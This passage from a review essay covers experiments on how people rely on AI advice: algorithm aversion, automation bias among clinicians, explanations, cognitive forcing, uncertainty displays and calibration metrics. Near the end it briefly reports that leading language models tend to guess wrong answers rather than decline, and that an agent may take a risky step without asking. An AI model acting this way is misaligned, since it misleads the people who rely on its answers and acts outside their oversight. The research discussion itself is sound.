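Many of the studies also asked participants about trust or confidence. Raees and Papangelis conclude that the answers do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, since someone can report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them. They base this on reading the studies and did not pool the correlations, so their conclusion doesn't tell us how weak the link between reported trust and appropriate reliance is. There is good reason to expect a weak link, though, because a questionnaire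 usually gives one score for the whole system, while appropriate reliance varies from case to case. Ana and Ben could both rate their trust at 5 out of 7 even if only one of them relies on the system appropriately.

Measuring only how often people agree with an AI can also miss changes in how much they rely on it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four of them. Some participants saw how uncertain the model was about each step of its reasoning. They agreed with the model no more often than the other participants, but they did fewer web searches and checked fewer of the links provided.

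### Agreement without influence among clinicians

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) applies a large set of measures to four medical studies. It reports 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the samples it describes add up to 314 people, 274 of them in endoscopy. The clinicians diagnosed real past cases, but in three of the four studies the AI was simulated, with a fixed accuracy of 70% or 80%.

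Two of the studies show how little agreement reveals. Twelve radiologists looking for knee injuries in MRI scans agreed with the AI on 71% of their final decisions, and seven orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures in X-rays agreed on 72%. Yet the radiologists changed only 6% of their decisions after seeing the advice, and the orthopaedists changed 24%. The odds of an error halved in the X-ray study but barely moved in the MRI study. (The X-ray result is fragile, as each orthopaedist judged only 12 images.)

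Much of the agreement between the radiologists and the AI in the MRI study would have occurred without any advice. Working alone, the radiologists were right on 79% of scans and the AI on 80%. If their errors were unrelated and each diagnosis was a simple yes or no, they would agree on about 67% of scans by chance (0.79 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.20).

Campagner and colleagues also calculate a score for appropriate reliance, which was only 0.28 in the MRI study and about 0.5 in the other three. The score counts cases where people correct a mistake by following right advice or reject wrong advice. If the person and the AI agree throughout, the case counts only if the person's confidence rises when both are right or falls when both are wrong. If a radiologist was right and already certain before seeing the AI agree, the case would not count. So the score of 0.28 does not mean that the radiologists misused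 the advice on 72% of scans.

When the radiologists had made a mistake and the AI's advice was right, they rejected it far more often than they accepted it. Campagner and colleagues suggest an information campaign to make them more aware of the technology's potential. I doubt this would help much. The AI was hardly more accurate than the radiologists, so following it more often regardless of the scan would gain almost nothing. They would have to learn which scans the AI was more likely to get right.

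### Relying too often, or on the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two problems. They define a person's reliance level as the share of initial disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. Then they compare the person's score, B, with three others. The baseline, R₀, is the score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. The benchmark, R, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always picks the answer with the better expected result. The constrained benchmark, Rₘ, is the score of the same ideal decision-maker when forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The two losses are:

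`reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)`

`discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)`

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

Ana and Ben have the same reliance level, since each followed the AI in 14 of 34 disagreements. Suppose the files contain enough information to show who is right every time. An ideal officer would then get 92 applications right. One who had to follow the AI exactly 14 times would choose 14 of the 22 where it was right and get 84. So both officers lose 8 right answers by following the AI too seldom. Ana loses another 6 by following it on the wrong applications, and Ben loses another 24. (Dividing by the 12 right answers that separate the ideal officer from the AI alone gives a reliance loss of 0.67 for both, and discrimination losses of 0.5 and 2.)

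If the files contained no such clues, nobody could reach 92, and the best policy would be to follow the AI every time. An officer who switched on 14 of the 34 disagreements, chosen at random, would average about 74 right answers. Ana's 78 suggests she can tell good advice from bad to some extent. Ben's 60 is much worse than guessing.

This distinction changed the interpretation of an earlier experiment. Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this hurt their results only a little. Following it on the wrong questions did far more harm, so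 a general warning to trust the AI less would have left most of the problem unsolved.

In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by adding their judgement to the AI's, so the experiment could hardly have shown whether people and AI complement each other.

The method's weak point is its benchmark. In their main estimates, Guo and colleagues let the ideal decision-maker learn from the same answers used to score it, an advantage no real participant has. This can exaggerate discrimination loss, although a more cautious estimate led them to the same conclusions. Campagner and colleagues object that the measure does not account for people rejecting wrong advice. This is true of the reliance level, but accepting wrong advice still lowers a person's score through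 discrimination loss.

Benk and Sokol also apply their objection about ill-defined decisions to this method, which works only after someone has specified the options and the value of each outcome.

### Can these measures stand in for adoption?

None of these measures show whether a firm has bought an AI tool or whether its staff open it. In a judge-advisor experiment everyone sees the advice, and Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that people consult it before they decide. At work, people can often choose whether to consult the tool. If Ana opened it on only 30 typical files out of 100, the AI would change about 4 of her decisions instead of 14, even though her RAIR and RSR on those files stayed the same.

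The measures are more useful for finding out whether staff follow advice. Agreement is the easiest to calculate from a firm's records, but it is the least informative. The others require an initial decision made before seeing the advice, and an officer who sees the score as soon as the file opens never makes one. RAIR and RSR also require the right answer, which the bank doesn't have for applicants it refused.

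Asking officers to decide first may also make them reluctant to abandon their first answer. Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders in an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues think this conclusion should be re-examined, because the best achievable scores differed between the two groups.

Some uses of AI do not fit these measures. Under full delegation, when adoption is complete, RAIR and RSR are undefined because no person makes a final decision. Raees and Papangelis point out that generative AI is also difficult to measure because its output often has no single right answer that people either accept or reject. If an officer rewrites a third of a credit report drafted by a chatbot, it is unclear whether that counts as a switch. Most of the studies also cover a single session, while an officer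 may use the same tool for years and change habits over that time.

A low RAIR comes closest to showing that distrust leads to worse decisions, because it means people turned down good advice. But they may have done so because they lacked time or because of a rule about who may overrule whom. They may also have been sensibly cautious, if they could not tell good advice from bad and the AI was no more accurate than they were.

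A bank could learn more by combining several measures in its own offices. It could hide the score on a random sample of files until the officer has entered a decision, and record how often officers open the tool on the rest. Once the loans fall due, it could work out how much good advice the officers rejected and how much bad advice they accepted. To include applicants it would normally refuse, it would also have to lend to a few of them at random and accept the losses.

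## Experiments on ignoring good advice and following bad advice

A firm's records seldom show why an officer rejected good advice. Experiments can reveal more about the reasons, because researchers control what people know about an adviser and when the adviser is wrong. Psychologists have run experiments on both ignoring good advice and following bad advice, but mostly separately and with different tasks. As a result, some findings suggest that people avoid algorithms and others that people obey them.

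### After people see an algorithm err

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They forecast how well real past students had done, using data such as test scores and interview ratings, and a statistical model made forecasts from the same data. One group practised on 15 students and learned the true results. Another watched the model do this, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

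The model was the better choice for every group. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in this task, and 90–97% larger in two studies where they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. In three of the four studies that tested this, the effect held even among those who had seen the model beat the human forecaster. The fourth study found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. Seeing the human forecaster's mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

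Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Some of their data suggest that part of the lost confidence in the machine was a justified correction. In the larger airline study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. Those who had watched the model expected it to get 15 right, and those who had practised expected to get 8 right themselves. Both expectations were about half as high but still too high, because the model actually got 6 right and people got 2.

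This doesn't explain why people then bet on themselves. Among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% chose it if they had not seen it perform, and 55% if they had. The eight-point difference is modest, and even without having seen the model make an error, more than a third of these people rejected it. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

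### How much control people want

Participants in these studies had to use the model for every forecast or not at all, whereas a loan officer can usually depart from a model's score. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let some participants change the model's forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict students' percentiles on a maths test, and told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

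How much people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In a second study, with 816 people recruited online, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. About 70% chose it when they could, whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. Those with a limit of 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by 1.3 percentiles on average. People who could make adjustments also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the model.

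Adjusting a forecast by two percentiles barely changes the accuracy of a model that is off by 17.5, so doubts about its accuracy cannot be the main reason these people rejected it. They seem to have disliked giving up control, and that reluctance, like moral objections to AI, would probably persist even with more evidence that the model is accurate. But the participants were students and online workers with at most a few dollars at stake, and a lender might be less willing to accept a model in return for so little control.

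### When people prefer the algorithm

In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that laypeople gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. They found this for numerical estimates about an image and for forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction.

The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers have cited the 2015 paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although it is about how people respond to seeing an algorithm err. When Dietvorst and colleagues' participants knew nothing about the model's performance, most of them chose the model.

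Some apparent distrust of algorithms may be confidence in one's own judgment. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, although this comparison is between separate experiments.

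Expertise has a similar effect. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. Of the findings from these experiments, this one is the most relevant to adoption at work, where people receiving advice usually have experience and an opinion of their own.

The type of task is a less convincing explanation. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, cite evidence that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, but laypeople preferred the algorithm even for romantic attraction, which is a subjective matter. *Algorithm Appreciation*, a short Boston University note on the research, repeats the suggestion that people accept algorithms more easily when deciding for others than for themselves. That doesn't separate the experiments neatly either, because Dietvorst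 and colleagues' participants were judging other people with their own bonus at stake.

### Asking for advice and handing over the decision

Park and colleagues studied everyday dilemmas with no agreed answer, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Their 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read replies from three AI advisers to each of eight dilemmas. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and justified it by those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons that mattered less to the participant. The third argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

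When choosing whom to ask, participants picked the adviser that shared their values but not their decision 40% of the time, the one that agreed with them on both 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. So they did not simply want an adviser that repeated their own view. However, the researchers inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have preferred the option that the "disagreeing" adviser recommended.

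Participants' preference for that adviser faded when they considered new tasks, and they became less willing to use any adviser as its role grew. They rejected all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about who should draft a message they could still edit, and 38% about letting an adviser act for them. These choices were hypothetical and showed which advisers people preferred, not whether they relied on right or wrong advice. But they are consistent with the adjustment experiments, in which many people accepted a machine's help as long as they kept some say over the result.

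### Following wrong advice

In experiments on automation bias, researchers usually make the machine wrong on chosen cases and observe what people do. In the classic example, a flight experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions.

Goddard and colleagues reviewed the research on such errors in 2012. As Romeo and Conti summarise it, experience and confidence in one's own decision made people less likely to over-rely on automation, while complex tasks, heavy workloads and time pressure made them more likely to. Goddard and colleagues thought the strongest influence was a general disposition to trust, which suggests that trust matters but does not fully explain the bias.

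*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a well-known experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

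| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so experience helped mainly when they were wrong. With wrong suggestions, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong. Because the figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with unaided readings, they do not show how much of the drop in accuracy came from being misled and how much from losing useful help.

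Two other experiments had an unaided baseline. In a 2026 study by Taib and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. They found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when working without it, and 39% when working with it. The additional misses were omission errors. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline. They report that right advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, but this probably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

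More accurate AI can make people less careful. In a field experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with AI recommendations of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI put less effort into checking it, and their assessments were less accurate than those of recruiters with the weaker AI. When a supplier makes its AI more accurate, the decisions people make with it may therefore not improve as much as the AI does.

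### Wrong advice from language models

Radiology software typically marks an image or suggests a category, but a language model can also offer an argument. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the original recommendations, while the other half received versions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases.

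Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning, which averaged 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original set and 76.1% with the flawed one. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14 points for reasoning and 18 for diagnosis.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the flawed set had no planted error. If both groups did equally well on the cases without errors, physicians in the flawed-advice group made the right first choice in only about 62% of the cases with an error. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some never saw the wrong advice.

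Even so, the trained physicians apparently resisted wrong advice more often than Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists did. This may be because they could ignore the AI and use other sources, or because the planted errors were easier to spot. Training did not make the physicians immune to wrong advice, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because there was no untrained group. There was also no group without AI.

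The same team ran a second trial with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They again planted errors in three of six cases, this time for all 72 physicians. Physicians who also saw ratings of each recommendation's likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

Physicians may also ignore good advice from language models. Sánchez describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did much better alone. The researchers suggested that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test this.

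### Why people follow a machine's mistakes

The simplest explanation is that following advice saves effort. Romeo and Conti cite research showing that people are more likely to trust a system too much when its output is hard to check. Sánchez suggests that this may explain why AI has helped more with detecting cancers than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Saving effort can be sensible if the AI is rarely wrong and its mistakes do little harm.

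Attention is a separate factor. Taib and colleagues tracked the readers' eyes and found that their gaze patterns changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong. This suggests that wrong prompts altered how the readers searched the image, so reminding them to think harder about what they saw might not have been enough.

People can defer to a human expert's authority as well as a machine's. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it impaired their diagnoses about equally. In Klingbeil's cooperation game, by contrast, only the AI label had a significant effect. This may be because physicians are used to consulting colleagues, while players of an unfamiliar game had less reason to value a human expert's opinion. Some of what researchers call automation bias is probably a more general readiness to take advice when unsure.

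Language models may make bad advice harder to reject, because confident, well-written text can make it seem stronger than it is. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to give people the same wrong diagnosis in polished and plain versions.

Finally, people may feel that the machine shares responsibility for the result. The registration of the 2025 trial, reproduced in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists this as a possible cause, along with overconfidence in technology and handing mental work to it. The trial measured the combined result, so its data can't separate these causes. The best evidence for shared responsibility is still Skitka's link between students' errors and their belief that the aid had taken over responsibility. But the students may have adopted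 that belief afterwards to excuse their mistakes.

### From planted errors to practice

By planting errors in the advice, researchers can measure the effect of wrong advice without waiting for a real failure or putting a patient at risk. These experiments measure how susceptible people are to wrong advice, but the harm in practice also depends on how often such advice occurs.

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI's suggestions were wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases. At that rate, inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy works out to about 62%. If they reacted in the same way to software that was wrong 5% of the time, their accuracy would be about 77%, only three points below the 79.7% they achieved with right suggestions. But they would probably react differently, because people who rarely see an error may check less, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study did with the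 better AI. The experiment could therefore overstate the total harm from wrong suggestions and still understate how likely people are to follow any single one.

A purported AI also makes different mistakes from a real one. Real software may fail on the same blurred images that confuse radiologists, and following it then barely lowers their accuracy because they would have been wrong anyway. It may also fail on images that any radiologist would get right. An experimenter who chooses the errors therefore largely determines how much following them can lower accuracy. Participants also know that no patient will suffer, which could make them less careful than they would be at work.

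Evidence from real care is more reassuring, though narrower. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which researchers checked whether physicians were adopting a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, so wholesale copying is unlikely. The test could have missed deference in the few cases where the chatbot was wrong, because a handful of errors would hardly change the notes as a whole.

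The aversion experiments are artificial in a different way, because participants learned the true answer after every practice forecast and could easily see the model's mistakes. A loan officer may wait years to learn that a score was wrong. Aversion caused by seeing errors should therefore be weaker in lending than in weather forecasting, where forecasters learn the outcome the next day.

### Which error is larger, and in whom?

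Whether people lose more right answers by ignoring good advice or by following bad advice depends partly on how often they have the chance to make each error. Suppose a person gets 70% of yes-or-no decisions right, an AI gets 95% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the AI is right in 28.5% of cases, and only the person is right in 3.5%. Rejecting one in eight of the AI's useful corrections would then lose about as many right answers as following all of its harmful suggestions. If the AI were right only 70% of the time, each kind of disagreement would make up 21% of cases, and the two errors would lose equally many right answers if made at the same rate.

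Over-reliance can therefore do more damage in experiments with many planted errors than it would with good software. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary second examination.

Experience in the task tends to reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists still gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, and Liu and colleagues report that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often. But the professional forecasters in Logg and colleagues' study lost accuracy because they discounted good advice, and Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study with a similar result. Experts' confidence in their own judgement probably contributes to both effects, and whether it helps or harms depends on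 whether the expert or the software is more accurate.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used AI advice in a national-security identification task. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to reject its advice, while those with a little knowledge tended to follow it too readily. This bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI could therefore lead some sceptics to trust it too much.

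Whether people follow a model's advice may depend as much on how the decision is set up as on who is making it. People often accepted wrong advice when it was on the screen and they could decide case by case, but many refused to let a model decide everything, even though it was more accurate. For a bank that shows scores to junior officers, the main concern is therefore over-reliance. If it asks senior officers to hand their decisions over to the same software, it can expect resistance, especially soon after the software makes a visible mistake.

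## Experiments on matching trust to accuracy

If a bank's junior officers follow a software score too readily while its senior officers resist it, the officers need better discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Raising or lowering everyone's trust can't solve both problems. Suppose officers follow 80% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. A warning that changes these figures to 70% and 40% has only lowered their trust. If it changes them to 80% and 40%, it has improved their discrimination.

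### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to help people spot advice that rests on bad reasons. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 online participants. Some answered the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, and others judged whether beer and book reviews were positive. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that had most influenced the recommendation.

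On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw its main explanation reached 88%. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, apparently because they took the explanation as a reason to agree.

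The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, the explanations improved accuracy by about 5%. Most people could see those mistakes, and they learned the right answer after every review, so they may have become more careful. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing arguments for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with it less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because doubting the AI's answer doesn't by itself tell a person what the right one is.

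Explanations may fail because checking them takes as much work as doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants chose one of four exits from a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

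The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest ones it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, since following them across the maze was tedious. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed the wrong advice, although only 15 people saw that version. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one. People seem to check advice when checking is easy and the result is worth the effort.

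A maze path is unusually easy to verify, because any path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall must be right. A fraud alert that points to two identical invoices is almost as easy to verify. A credit score is harder, because its explanation usually lists the factors that raised or lowered it. A loan officer can confirm that the applicant's income is correct, but that doesn't show whether the applicant will repay.

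*Unveiling the hidden layer*, a 2026 paper by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, tested explanations of this second kind. Its 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. About half of them also saw how much each feature of a car had contributed to the AI's answer. People who found the AI more transparent switched to its answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. They also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with following wrong advice.

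However, Matschak and colleagues randomised who saw explanations, not who found the AI transparent, so people who already trusted the AI may have rated it as more transparent. The correlation between being shown explanations and switching to wrong advice was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. The experiment provides a plausible account of how explanations could increase over-reliance, but it doesn't establish that they did.

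The format of an explanation can matter a good deal. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working without AI. The gains from the other two formats were smaller and could have been due to chance.

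When the model was wrong, radiologists gave its diagnosis in 30% of cases if they saw its reasoning, 25–31% if they saw only the diagnosis, and 63–80% if the diagnosis headed a list of five. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's mistakes, but the data support this only in comparison with the list. Compared with seeing the diagnosis alone, seeing the reasoning mainly made radiologists more willing to accept right answers. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75%). Some of the agreement with wrong diagnoses may be coincidence, because the radiologists did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice.

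The list was the most harmful format, perhaps because radiologists who saw five named options were less likely to think of a sixth. Doctors use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early, but even a format that is good medical practice can make an AI's mistakes harder to reject.

Explanations also do little to persuade people who refuse to use a model at all. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 people forecast bicycle rentals and showed some of them how the model used the weather and the time of day. The explanation did not significantly increase the number who chose the model, but letting people adjust its forecasts did, as in the earlier experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues.

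### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing interrupts the habit of accepting advice at a glance. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. In one version, people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

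The simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. On those meals, people followed the AI 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without it. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without it. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from the AI's errors.

Over all the meals, forcing made almost no difference, with 57% correct compared with 56%. Together, these figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right. It raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on meals where the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other error rates, forcing would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about one time in five.

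Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 files would add 50 minutes to a loan officer's work. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. If a bank let its officers vote on the interface, they could therefore choose one that makes them catch fewer errors.

The benefit may also depend on the person. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, including the substitute, from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient, so the evidence for unequal benefits is mixed.

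Asking people to decide first can also backfire. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis but hardly helped those who had. Deciding first could make experts who already discount good advice rely on it even less.

### Showing how unsure the AI is

A language model's wording often doesn't show how uncertain the model is. To generate text, the model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and researchers can use these to estimate its confidence in an answer, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence with the judgments of 301 participants, who read the models' answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models tested are now old.

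People overestimated the models' accuracy, and the models' internal confidence was a better guide to which answers were right than people's judgments were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length added no accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations in low-, medium- and high-confidence language. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate on average, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

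Matching a model's wording to its confidence helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones because it gives them information they did not have. But the researchers deliberately chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely. In ordinary use, a model may be highly confident about nearly everything, and its wording would then give users much less information. The experiment also measured mainly what people believed about the answers, and people can doubt an answer but still use it because they have no better one.

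Villavicencio and colleagues did measure decisions. They tested three displays: the scores for each reasoning step, a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and red shading on uncertain words. None made people significantly more accurate. With the step scores, people opened a link to check on 32% of medical questions, down from 56%. The shading raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, and the increase was about the same whether the model was right or wrong.

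The researchers did not select the answers for the quality of the uncertainty scores, and they note that models are often overconfident even when wrong. Showing a poor estimate in more detail doesn't improve it, and may make the system look more careful than it is and so discourage people from checking elsewhere.

### When an AI corrects an expert

People affected by a decision often deal only with the expert, who may have used AI. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied 157 people who planned their courses with a simulated academic adviser. Some advisers overlooked an invalid course. Depending on the group, the adviser noticed the mistake unaided, found it by consulting an AI, or was corrected by an AI that monitored the conversation. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

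Participants trusted advisers less after they made a mistake and were less willing to use them again. The AI gained no corresponding trust for catching the mistake. Trust in the adviser fell least when the AI monitored the conversation automatically, but the differences between the arrangements could have been due to chance.

Participants were reasonable not to trust the AI much more after a single successful correction. The damage to the adviser may matter more for adoption. A professional who expects clients to see every correction has a reason to avoid the tool, however good it is. If the AI checks the work before the client sees it, the professional avoids that damage, but the client doesn't learn how often the professional or the AI is wrong.

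### Calibration error in the AI

These remedies can only pass on what the AI's confidence reveals about its mistakes. Researchers often judge that confidence by its expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps:

`calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers × |confidence − accuracy|)`

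Suppose loan software gives 100 recommendations. It is 95% confident in 50 of them, and 45 of those (90%) are right. It is 75% confident in the other 50, and 25 of those (50%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 25 percentage points, so the calibration error, which is the average gap, is 15 points.

A competing program that states 70% confidence on every file and is right on 70 of the 100 has a calibration error of zero. Yet the overconfident software is more useful, because an officer can learn that its "75%" recommendations are right only half the time. The bank could remove the calibration error by relabelling 95% as 90% and 75% as 50%, but that wouldn't make anyone better at picking out the wrong recommendations.

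A different metric, AUROC, measures this ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The competing program scores 0.5, no better than chance, and the overconfident software scores about 0.74. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that language models typically score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

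At that level, avoiding errors means giving up many correct answers. If the bank used only the software's 50 confident recommendations, the error rate would fall from 30% to 10%, but the bank would lose 25 of the 70 correct recommendations. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a model has to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

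Calibration is harder to measure in software agents. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that an agent repeatedly has to choose whether to act, look for more evidence, check its work or ask for help. Measures such as calibration error come from tests in which a system sorts items into categories, and they miss failures in these choices. An agent might be well calibrated about its final answer but have taken a risky step earlier without asking.

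### How often models guess

According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, most leading models rarely decline to answer and instead guess when they lack an answer, so they answer more questions but also make more mistakes.

Four hypothetical models each answer 60 of 100 factual questions correctly. They differ only in their guessing rate, which is the share of the other 40 questions that they answer wrongly instead of declining to answer.

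| Model | Guessing rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 24 | 71% |
| B | 50% | 20 | 75% |
| C | 10% | 4 | 94% |
| D | 5% | 2 | 97% |

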